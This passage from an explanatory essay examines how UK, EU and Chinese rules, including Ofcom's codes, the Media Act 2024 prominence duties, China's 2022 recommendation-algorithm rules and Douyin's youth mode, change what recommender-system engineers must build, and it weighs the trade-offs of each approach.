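To comply, an engineer needs an estimate of which users are children, a model that flags harmful items, and a filter that applies regardless of an item's predicted engagement. Both the age estimates and the flagging model will make mistakes. A charity's film about recovering from anorexia may use many of the same words and images as a post that encourages anorexia, so a strict filter could hide the film from the children it was made for.

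Under Ofcom's separate code on illegal content, a service that has enough risk of such content and already tests recommender changes on live users should also measure whether a change is likely to expose people to more of it. An engineer who used to compare only watch time between two groups now needs this second measure before launch. This duty is closer to engineers' existing practice than any other in the three jurisdictions. However, the code does not include a rule for weighing a 1% rise in watch time against a slight rise in exposure.

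Once the harmful items are gone, the company may rank the rest by engagement. A child's feed could consist of harmless clips that are very hard to stop watching, and the codes' feed rules would barely restrict such a feed. The government has also announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which LaCasse mentions alongside Australia's in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The codes would then mainly protect 16- and 17-year-olds on the services that the ban covers.

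### Prominence for public-service programmes

The UK has plans to promote content as well as hide it. The Media Act 2024 requires the main smart-TV systems to give "appropriate prominence" to the apps of public-service broadcasters such as the BBC, ITV and Channel 4. The Act does not cover what YouTube recommends inside its app. In July 2025 Ofcom called for public-service programmes to be prominent on YouTube, on fair commercial terms, and for the government to prepare legislation if YouTube and the broadcasters could not agree. In their June 2026 consultation, ministers consider whether trustworthy news should also be prominent on social media.

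An engineer could carry out such a rule in two ways. Multiplying the scores of public-service programmes by 1.3 would raise one from 0.5 to 0.65, still below a prank video at 0.8. Reserving one of the first ten places for these programmes would guarantee that one appears, though not that anyone watches it, and the system could still choose the programme that best suits the viewer. A regulator can check a reserved place more easily than a multiplier.

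The reserved place might not hold anything educational, because ITV's public-service output includes soap operas. A rule based on who made a programme is therefore a poor substitute for one based on its purpose. The rule would also give ministers and Ofcom some indirect influence over what people see first. Broadcasters decide what to make, but the government sets the BBC's charter and Parliament can change which broadcasters qualify. Having an independent body use published criteria and accept applications from small producers would reduce both problems.

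### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China regulates the goals of ranking most directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Several of the articles have clear consequences for engineers:

| Article | Duty | What an engineer must change |
|---|---|---|
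| 8 | Do not use models that induce addiction or excessive spending | Review the objective regularly and limit signals that reward compulsive use |
| 10 | Do not record illegal or harmful keywords as a user's interests | Delete such labels from profiles, so that nothing can match them |
| 11 | Present content that fits "mainstream values" on home screens, trending lists and similar places | Reserve prominent positions for approved material |
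| 17 | Let users turn off recommendations or choose ones not based on their personal characteristics, and delete their labels | Build a second ranking and an editable profile |
| 18 | Do not lead minors into addiction or unsafe imitation, and make beneficial content easy for them to find | Build separate models or collections for minors |

Article 17 resembles Article 38 of the DSA, but it also applies to smaller services and gives users the right to delete labels, which the DSA does not require. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the regulator. Fines under these rules are at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the authorities can also order a service to stop updating its content, which would cost a video app far more.

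Article 8 goes further than any EU or UK law now in force because it forbids a type of model instead of requiring companies to assess its risks. But it is just as vague, because it doesn't define addiction. A company could remove streaks, keep ranking by watch time and say it had complied.

### Youth modes that favour educational content

Chinese apps also offer youth modes, which have their own content and time limits. In September 2021 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, put all users it knew to be under 14 into such a mode. They could watch for 40 minutes a day, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The mode offered material such as science experiments, museum exhibits and explanations of natural scenery.

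A regulation on protecting minors online has required video, social media, livestreaming and gaming services to offer such modes since January 2024. The regulator issued guidelines later that year recommending content for five age bands. Children under three should mainly get nursery songs and early learning, mostly as audio. Recommended content for 8- to 12-year-olds includes general knowledge, life skills and suitable entertainment.

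China provides the clearest case of a state setting a different goal for a different audience. Douyin gives adults a feed built to hold their attention, but it must give a ten-year-old a collection chosen to benefit children. Its engineers therefore need a separate set of items, labelled by age and subject, and a ranking for children that draws only on that set.

The rules specify kinds of content, but they do not require anyone to measure learning. A company can still rank the approved videos by engagement, as with TikTok's STEM feed. Children can also avoid the mode by borrowing a grandparent's phone, because the app then treats them as adults.

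The more serious objection is that the state decides what counts as beneficial. The rules that protect children from addictive feeds also require companies to promote "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content in line with the Communist Party's values. A youth mode can present both a video on how volcanoes form and one that praises the government as education, and a child cannot tell that the second was included for a different reason.

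That objection concerns who chooses the content, and it doesn't rule out an educational default for children. A democratic government could require a children's mode, leave the selection to several independent reviewers and publish their criteria. Parents could then choose among the reviewers, and researchers could test which selection taught children most.
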